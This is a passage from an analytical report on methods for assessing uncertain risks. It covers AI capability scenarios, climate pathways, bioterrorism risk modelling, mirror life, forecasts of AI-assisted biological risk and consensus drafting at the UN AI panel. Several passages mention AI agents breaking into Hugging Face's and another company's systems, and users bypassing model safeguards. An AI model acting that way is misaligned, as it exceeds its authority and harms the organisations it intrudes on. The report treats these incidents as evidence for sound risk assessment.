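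These measurements are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times changed the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the 40-hour figure is too high by that factor, the correct figure is still about 17 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so progress across that range was easier than it looked. This casts more doubt on the trend before 2025 than on the recent gains, which involve much longer tasks.

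A more serious problem is that the tests may not represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. In the November report that Naam used, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That is close to the "stalls" figure, but it had doubled from 23% in March, so progress had not stalled on this measure either.

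Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hobbs and colleagues' main scenarios assume that AI's various abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. One of their variations, in which AI advances in coding and mathematics but not in judgement, fits 2026 better. However, they attached it to the "stalls" scenario, and AI is now far more capable than it is in that scenario.

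Evidence also supports the pathway behind "accelerates". METR's study of Anthropic's research found that the capabilities of the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI's own contribution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the twofold figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and good ideas get harder to find. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the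 evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the result, which also covers only one company.

"Progress stalls" is therefore no longer defensible as written, because it requires the best systems of 2030 to resemble those of 2025. AI could still level off at a higher level of ability, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a plateau after 2027 as one possibility. "Progress slows" now looks doubtful for software, but may still turn out right for robots and social skills. Events so far fit "continues" and "accelerates" better. Anyone using the set now should replace its lowest scenario with a plateau that starts from the systems of late 2026.

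### Whether to attach probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It said that none of them was the most likely, and it gave them no probabilities.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in May 2001 that governments could not decide how much to spend on avoiding dangerous warming without knowing how likely it was. If experts refused to estimate the probabilities, he added, decision-makers would make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias.

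Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who both helped write the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the case against assigning probabilities, which is that when experts do not know or disagree about how a system works, their probabilities may misrepresent the uncertainty.

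Schneider's prediction came true that same July, when climate scientists who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights still favor some outcomes, because the probability of each outcome depends on how many scenarios happen to include it. If three out of four scenarios have high emissions, high emissions get a probability of 75%.

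Future emissions depend partly on what the readers of the assessment decide. To estimate the probability of high emissions, experts have to predict whether governments will act, and publishing the estimate may affect what governments do. This problem does not arise for a physical question, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. An assessment body can therefore be more confident about the probabilities of outcomes within a scenario than about the probability of the scenario itself. If it gives no probabilities for the scenarios, though, readers will guess them, so it is better to give rough ranges and state which policies they assume.

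### The highest-emission pathway

Climate scientists later adopted a new set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heat per square metre that the Earth would absorb by 2100. It combines a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which made it look like a forecast of what would happen without new policies.

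Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which falling clean energy prices had made increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway that year. They found it matched actual cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and considered it useful for planning up to mid-century.

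Both claims can be true because emission pathways differ little in their first 15 years. A pathway's good match with actual emissions up to 2020 is therefore weak evidence about coal use in 2100.

Whether such an extreme pathway belongs in the range depends on the decision. *Global-Change Scenarios* argues that governments deciding whether to cut emissions need to see what happens if they do nothing, so extreme pathways should stay in. Someone building a sea wall can't influence global emissions, and may reasonably drop an extreme pathway if its early effects would probably drive governments to act. The problem with RCP8.5 was mostly its label. A label such as "no climate policy and five times as much coal" would have made the pathway's assumptions clear.

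### Storylines and worst cases

A storyline describes one chain of events in detail without assigning it a probability. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues recommended storylines to climate scientists in 2018. A researcher can, for example, take a past storm and calculate how much more rain it would bring in a warmer climate. For AI, an assessor could start from the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and work out what the agents could have done if nobody had stopped them for a month. A storyline helps an emergency planner find weak points, but gives no information about how often such events will happen.

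Worst cases are harder to justify, because someone can always imagine a worse one. In *The worst-case scenario*, Schneider describes a world with 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. He recalls briefing a US senator in 1988 on "disproportionate surprises" from climate change. The details of those surprises were still unclear when he wrote.

In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists report separately which outcomes they have shown to be possible, which they have ruled out, and which they have not settled either way. He counted an outcome as shown to be possible if someone had shown that it is consistent with everything already known. Considering only those outcomes would exclude real dangers that nobody has managed to model, as the ozone hole was in early 1985, but if scientists accepted every outcome that nobody had ruled out,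 they would have to include almost anything.

By this standard, Hobbs and colleagues use "plausible" in a weak sense, since they mean that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of their scenarios. An assessment body should report both the worst outcome that someone has shown to be possible and the worst that nobody has ruled out. We know an AI agent can break into another company's systems, for example, because it has happened. Nobody has ruled out AI that far exceeds human abilities in every field by 2030, which is another of the OECD variations.

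### Choosing without an agreed probability

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, but only if AI progress accelerates. On average, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of acceleration exceeds the cost divided by the loss, which is 10% here. To apply this rule, experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 10%.

If they cannot agree even on that, a third option may help. Say the government can prepare the precaution for a cost of 2 and put it into effect when the indicators change, which would reduce the loss to 15. A regret table shows how much worse each option turns out than the best choice for that scenario:

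| Option | Total cost, no acceleration | Total cost, acceleration | Regret, no acceleration | Regret, acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare | 2 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Full precaution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, at 7. It also has the lowest average cost for any probability between about 2.4% and 53%, so experts who estimate the probability at 5% and 40% can support the same choice.

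A serious weakness of minimising the maximum regret is that a single extreme scenario can decide the result. The rule favours the full precaution if someone adds a future, however far-fetched, in which only that option averts a loss of 10,000, and rejects it if someone adds one in which the precaution itself does great damage. Expert bodies therefore need to apply Betz's distinction before they draw up the table, and should show whether the choice changes when they remove each scenario in turn.

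Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses many more possible futures. Analysts start with a proposed plan and calculate its results under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely those conditions are, when the question is much narrower.

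Lawmakers can use a small range of scenarios to test AI rules. Suppose a law takes three years to pass and sets a fixed limit on the length of task that an AI system may carry out unsupervised. If the length of task that systems can handle doubles every seven months, it will be about 35 times as long by the time the law takes effect. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 1,000 times as long. A fixed limit fails in both scenarios, but a law that lets a regulator revise the limit every six months might work in either.

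### How a range can mislead

- **The range is too narrow.** The OECD scenarios cover almost every level of capability for 2030, but within about a year the measured task length had overtaken their fastest path. Authors should check the range for next year as well as for the final date. They can also ask reviewers to imagine that the outcome fell outside it and explain why.
- **Readers treat the middle scenario as the forecast.** *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that many authors produce an even number of scenarios for this reason. The OECD has four, but the three trajectories in the UK government's set have a middle one, in which progress continues on current trends. Readers also ignore much of what they receive. Of the IPCC's 40 emission scenarios, most later analyses used two or three.
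- **Vivid detail passes for likelihood.** In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave 0.47%. The longer story cannot be more likely, since it includes the shorter one. Authors who need a detailed narrative should print the bare conditions beside it and ask for probabilities only for those.

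## Biosecurity assessments

A biological attack is deliberate, unlike the thinning of the ozone layer or an accidental reactor meltdown. People planning one can study a government's defences and look for a way around them. An estimate of how likely a particular attack is may therefore go out of date as soon as a government acts on it.

Much of the evidence is also secret. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 and broke it by building the largest covert programme in history. Other governments discovered this only between 1989 and 1992, so anyone counting publicly known programmes before then would have missed it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also spent four years trying and failing to produce and spread two pathogens.

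Experts disagree about what the few publicly known cases of bioterrorism mean. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and many officials took this as a sign that worse attacks would follow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory, whose capabilities were far beyond those of any terrorist group.

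### Probabilities for an intelligent adversary

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, most of it classified. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using event trees like those in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given agent, manage to acquire it, and so on. Analysts then used computer models to estimate the casualties.

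The department asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, to review the work. Five members of the review committee explained its verdict in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected mainly that the analysts had treated a terrorist's choices as events with fixed probabilities, like earthquakes or pump failures. Terrorists, however, choose whatever best serves their aims, given the obstacles they see.

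For example, suppose terrorists can carry out attack A, which would kill 1,000 people, or attack B, which would kill 800. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the terrorists will choose A. The government can spend its whole budget defending against A or split it between the two attacks.

| Spending | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Average, with choices fixed at 70% and 30% | Deaths if attackers pick the deadlier option |
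|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 940 | 1,000 |
| All on A | 100 | 800 | 310 | 800 |
| Split | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Attackers who notice new defences against A will switch to B, and splitting the budget then saves 300 more lives than spending everything on A. Spending everything on A looks best if the probabilities are treated as fixed.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes every threat look negligible. They say that before September 2001, experts would have given a low probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as the target and aircraft as the weapon. This argument is weaker, because any detailed scenario should have a low probability, and the total risk comes from adding up all the scenarios. The total is too low only if analysts have left out or underestimated some of them.

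The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The department's tool was meant to help officials compare defences, but they couldn't easily use it for that. The council's committee unanimously advised against basing later assessments on it.

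It proposed three alternatives, all of which calculate the attackers' best move instead of asking experts to guess it. One treats both sides' choices as decisions and uses probabilities only for things neither side controls. Another has three stages, in which the government invests in defences, the attackers see them and respond, and the government reacts with what it has. The third uses game theory, with random variation in the consequences.

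These models depend on assumptions about what attackers want and know. In the last column of the table, attackers are assumed to know every defence, want to kill as many people as possible and be competent enough to carry out either attack. Aum Shinrikyo was not that competent. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between the last two columns, so an assessment body should report both and say whether the best defence differs between them. It could also keep the event tree and ask experts for new probabilities under each proposed defence, though that would mean asking many more questions.

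### A Delphi survey, ten years later

In 2015 the US government was preparing to assess the risks and benefits of research that could make viruses more dangerous. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that judging the security risks of such research first requires estimating how likely anyone is to use biological weapons. They surveyed a panel of experts using the Delphi method. The experts' mean estimate of the probability of a large-scale biological attack within ten years was 57.5%, but individual estimates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

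That mean provides little information, because random guesses between 0% and 100% would average about 50%. The more useful finding is that the specialists still disagreed, after seeing one another's reasoning, about whether an attack was very unlikely or almost certain.

The ten years ended in 2025, and no government has publicly confirmed a large-scale attack during that period. COVID-19 does not count because American intelligence agencies, though they disagreed about its origin, concluded that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. The mean forecast of 57.5% left a 42.5% chance of no attack, so the outcome is only weak evidence against it. The outcome is stronger evidence against the most worried panellists' forecasts, since someone who had said 90% gave it a probability of only 10%, one-ninth of the probability given by someone who had said 10%.

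A decade without a known attack does not prove that the danger was small. Defences or intelligence work may have deterred attackers, or investigators may have mistaken an attack for a natural outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers and learned of the attack only about a year later.

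*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes 14 questions on biological risks from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%.

### Ranking threats without probabilities

The US Department of Defense later asked the National Academies which uses of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, should worry it most. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) gave no probabilities. It compared about a dozen capabilities on four factors:

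- how easy the technology is to use
- how well the result would work as a weapon
- what skills, money and organisation an attacker would need
- how well defenders could prevent, detect or limit an attack

For each factor, the committee placed one capability on a scale from low to high concern, then placed the others one by one in relation to it. The committee used a wide bar for uncertain or variable cases. One category covered such different organisms that its bar became very wide, so the committee split it in two. Finally, the members compared the capabilities as a whole and ranked them.

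The committee did not average the factor scores to set the final rank. One capability in the top group scored high on the first factor, medium-high on the second, medium on the third and medium-low on the fourth. Its average on a five-point scale would be 3.5, a little above the middle. It was placed in the top group mainly because the technology was already so easy to use. The committee ranked a technique for spreading a harmful trait from parents to children at the bottom, because an attacker would have to wait generations for the trait to spread.

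The method suits an adaptive adversary better than fixed probabilities do, because the committee did not have to guess which attack someone would choose. But the committee left out whether anyone intends to attack, which it would probably have needed classified information to judge. It therefore produced a ranking of vulnerabilities, in which the top item could still be very unlikely. A minister could not use the ranking to decide whether to spend the next million on biodefence or on something else.

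The most reusable part of the National Academies report is its list of the bottlenecks that hold back each capability and the developments that would remove them. The National Academies called the ranking a snapshot, and readers can use the list to see when the ranking needs to be redone.

### Mirror life, a danger that does not exist yet

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed. None exists, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one.

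Adamala, Agashe and colleagues assess the risk in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* by reasoning from mechanisms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. Containment could fail through an accident, or someone could repeat the work without the safety features, and no treatment could protect whole ecosystems. They write that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

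"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" gives no probability of harm. In the philosopher Gregor Betz's terms, the outcome has been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. The paper still recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build them, which is easier to defend here than for most technologies. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without living cells, so a ban would sacrifice few benefits, and even a small probability of such a large harm would justify it.

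The warning is more credible because most of the scientists behind it were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The synthetic biologist John Glass recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everybody at a workshop that year thought the idea was "cool". He later became one of the warning's two corresponding authors.

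Critics mostly question the evidence. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop without endorsing any speaker's view. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might stop anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. He and Lynn Rothschild also raised survivorship bias: biologists' data come from organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of ones that did not, so a new organism may be less likely to survive than the data suggest.

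Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) question the focus on a ban in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. They want a more nuanced debate about the technologies that lead towards mirror life but also have benefits of their own. Two of the five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the warning, so the two positions are compatible.

Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning about mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings. Participants at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few.

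This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of institutions suggests. WHO drew heavily on the original paper. A fund advised by 11 of the paper's authors requested the National Academies workshop. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, co-wrote two RAND papers on the subject in 2026. The German review is the best independent check, but the reviewers were also judging an argument about an organism that nobody can test.

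Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which does not require a living mirror cell. There is probably time for this, because Adamala and colleagues thought the technology was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise starting now on measures that take years, such as treaties and laws.

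### Forecasts of how AI changes the risk

Experts had much less time to assess the risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

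The median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, which makes the baseline obsolete as well. A forecaster who held both of those views could have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Now that it has arrived, her forecast for 2028 should be 1.5%, unless she has learned something else since.

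The experts also assessed two safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and prevented users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and if the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the increase in risk. This is optimistic if attackers can switch to an unprotected model or a supplier in a country without screening.

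In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025, a National Academies committee assessed what existing AI tools for biology could do and found none that could design a new virus from scratch. Suitable training data were lacking, and anyone with a design would still have to make it work in a laboratory. The committee advised the government to watch for new data and capabilities that would change this conclusion. That September, researchers announced that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Designing a virus that infects people would be a different and harder task, but the announcement was the kind of development the committee had said to watch for.

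### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly examines how much AI models help beginners at a laboratory bench, which the models' test scores do not show. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters turned off. Neither group received instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

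Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. In both groups, people rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they did not finish.

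In the analysis that produced the factor of 1.4, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, so multiplying 1.4 along a causal chain would be a mistake. Five steps would give a more than fivefold increase. The tasks also didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since AI models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

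Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, which suggests that the risk rose earlier than expected. But they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, which suggests that a high test score adds less risk than expected. The link between test scores and danger is the weakest part of the forecast, and the estimate of 1.5% depends on it. A trial with current models would be the best way to check that link.

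### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI developers had to decide on safeguards before the trial's results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological misuse because its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though the company had not established that it was. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

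Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model doubles a novice's chance of success. The range for the trial's pooled result, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the data neither show that AI helps nor rule out a doubling. A developer that reads the data correctly would still add no safeguards if it waits for proof of danger, but would add them if it requires proof of safety.

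"We could not rule it out" is therefore partly a statement about the tests. A larger trial might narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.3, which would remove the reason for the safeguards even though the model had not changed. It might instead narrow the range to between 2.1 and 2.6, which would show that the risk exists. Citing the 2025 safeguards as evidence that AI was already helping people make biological weapons confuses failing to rule out a risk with finding that it exists.

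The cautious rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. Under this rule, a company whose tests are too poor to prove its model is safe must keep safeguards that annoy its customers, including biologists with legitimate questions. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a company with poor tests could release its model without them.

But no test can rule out every danger, so a developer using this rule should say in advance how large an effect it needs to exclude and what result would let it remove the safeguards.

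## What consensus drafting leaves out

Assessment bodies usually publish only text that all, or nearly all, of their members accept. This keeps one member's pet theory out of the report. It also tends to remove claims about unlikely, severe outcomes, because those attract the most objections.

### How agreement trims the tail

Suppose five experts are writing a sentence about how far the sea could rise by 2100. The highest figures they would each accept are 60, 80, 100, 150 and 200 centimetres. If a majority is enough, they can write that the rise could reach 100 centimetres. If everyone must agree, they can write only 60, although four of the five think the rise could be larger.

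Those four would also block a sentence saying that the sea will rise no more than 60 centimetres, so the rule does not inherently favour low figures. But it leaves anything higher out of the text, and many readers take that omission as reassurance.

When everyone in a large group must agree, even slight doubts can keep a claim out of a report. If each of 40 members independently has a 99% chance of accepting a sentence, all of them will accept it 67% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 13%. The effect is weaker in practice because members negotiate and defer to specialists. Claims about unlikely, extreme outcomes can be especially vulnerable because they may rest on one disputed mechanism, while a central estimate often has many studies behind it. Members may also fear a false alarm more than an omission, since critics notice false alarms sooner.

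Careful wording can keep some information about unlikely, extreme outcomes in a consensus statement. All five experts might agree that nobody can rule out a rise of 2 metres, because they can accept this without thinking it likely. However, a planner can't tell from this statement how likely such a rise is.

### The 2007 sea-level range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. It noted in the heading above these figures that they excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The IPCC had assumed that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. It added that the top figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that it could not rule out larger values or give an upper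 bound.

Many readers forgot that the IPCC's 2007 maximum of 59 centimetres excluded rapid ice loss. The previous range, published in 2001, had been 9 to 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk. In February 2007 a Wall Street Journal editorial, relying on an account of a draft, said the UN had halved its high-end estimate. The IPCC explained in a footnote that the two ranges would have been similar if the earlier authors had treated uncertainty in the same way. The 2001 range had also left out rapid ice loss from West Antarctica, but by 2007 satellites had shown glaciers there and in Greenland speeding up. Scientists therefore had more reason to worry, even though the published maximum had fallen.

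Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticised the range that September in *The Limits of Consensus*. They accepted that consensus had helped to establish the basic science of climate change, but argued that governments now also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. They also argued that policymakers remember a published number after forgetting its caveats. They wanted assessors to make more use of evidence from past climates and of expert elicitation where models were inadequate.

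The need for agreement was only one cause of the omission. The IPCC also said that the published literature gave it no basis for estimating the missing ice-sheet process. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which draws on interviews with IPCC authors, found that new observations had undermined the earlier consensus on West Antarctica. It attributes the difficulty of agreeing on a replacement partly to how the IPCC had chosen its authors and divided them into writing groups. A different voting rule would not have supplied the missing ice-sheet model, but the IPCC could still have published a rough range with a warning.

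People who had to plan for unlikely, extreme outcomes sought estimates outside the consensus reports. In 2008 a Dutch government commission on flood defences advised planners to allow for 65 to 130 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, including the sinking of the land.

The IPCC gradually restored the upper tail of its sea-level projections. In 2013 it said that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by up to several tenths of a metre above its likely range. In 2021 it presented a possible rise of almost 2 metres by 2100, based partly on the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation, as a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline. It showed this as a dashed line on the same graph as the main projections and added that the rise could reach 5 metres by 2150. Governments approved the summary line by line, as they had in 2007, so a consensus procedure can keep the upper tail if authors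 present it separately and label it.

### Whether assessments usually understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Sea level, one of their examples, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, but the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 was under 2. They attribute the tendency mainly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which would affect a scientist working alone as well as a committee.

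Brysse and colleagues also cite Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), who found that new climate findings reported in American newspapers were over twenty times as likely to be worse than expected as better than expected. Newspapers may prefer alarming findings, which weakens this evidence. Brysse and colleagues also chose their own examples, and they acknowledge that assessments sometimes overpredict. Oppenheimer co-wrote their paper and the two critiques of the sea-level range, so the three are not independent.

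Some assessments have clearly overstated risks. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked. The world has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases, including CFCs, grew less than the IPCC had assumed. In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it withdrew the claim in 2010. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency then checked the volume's regional conclusions and found that the summaries mostly picked out negative effects and did not make clear enough that this focus on risks was deliberate. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol took his name off the summary of the next volume on impacts because he considered it alarmist.

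Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s with the rise observed over the following 30 years. The IPCC had projected almost 8 centimetres, and the actual rise was about 9. But it had underestimated the ice sheets' share by about 2 centimetres. The total was nearly right because other errors partly offset this one.

Experts writing a consensus report are most likely to understate a risk when it depends on a process they consider possible but cannot model, and most likely to overstate risk in choosing which harms to cover. A report can do both, by giving too much space to a danger and setting its upper estimate too low. The evidence therefore does not support raising every figure in a consensus report.

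### The UN Panel's "floor"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its 40 members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks. At the launch in July 2026, according to the UN transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation.

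Ressa also called the report the minimum on which all the members agreed. In a disclaimer, however, the members affirm only "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous", and say that no member has to endorse every point. Some findings may therefore be more alarming than some members would accept, so the report is not strictly a minimum. How close it comes depends on how many objections it took to remove a sentence, and the panel has not published a rule for that.

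According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the UN's AI panel would set its working methods. A plenary of all member states decides the rules in the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity.

The panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary gives no probability or number of victims, and its first example groups fraud and disinformation with biotechnology. In a United Nations press release, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People who think the chance is one in a million and people who think it is one in three can both accept these statements, so they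 are easy to agree on but of little use for setting a budget.

The panel says it covers only some of the most pressing risks, so a risk it leaves out is not necessarily small.

The disagreement was easier to see by September. A former Anthropic employee had claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asked about this, panel member Joelle Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the latter. In its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise separated what the incident showed from possible future developments. Making this separation is a better way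 to handle disputed extreme risks than looking for a single sentence everyone can accept.

### Critics of the panel's framing

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They also think it gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics. Both criticisms can be right, since members can choose a topic because it worries them and then cut the most worrying claims about it.

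Their complaint about evidence is also fair. The panel warns that AI developers largely design their own safety evaluations, yet it relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about capabilities. It does not explain how it corrects for this.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the UN panel dropped objectives altogether, describing systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for drawing attention away from the people who build the systems. But the change began at the OECD, before the panel existed, and deleting disputed words is a common way to reach agreement. Elsewhere the panel does hold people responsible.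 Its discussion of information and democracy, for example, calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, makes a related complaint that the panel describes harms to children but leaves out the profit motive behind them.

### Members' interests

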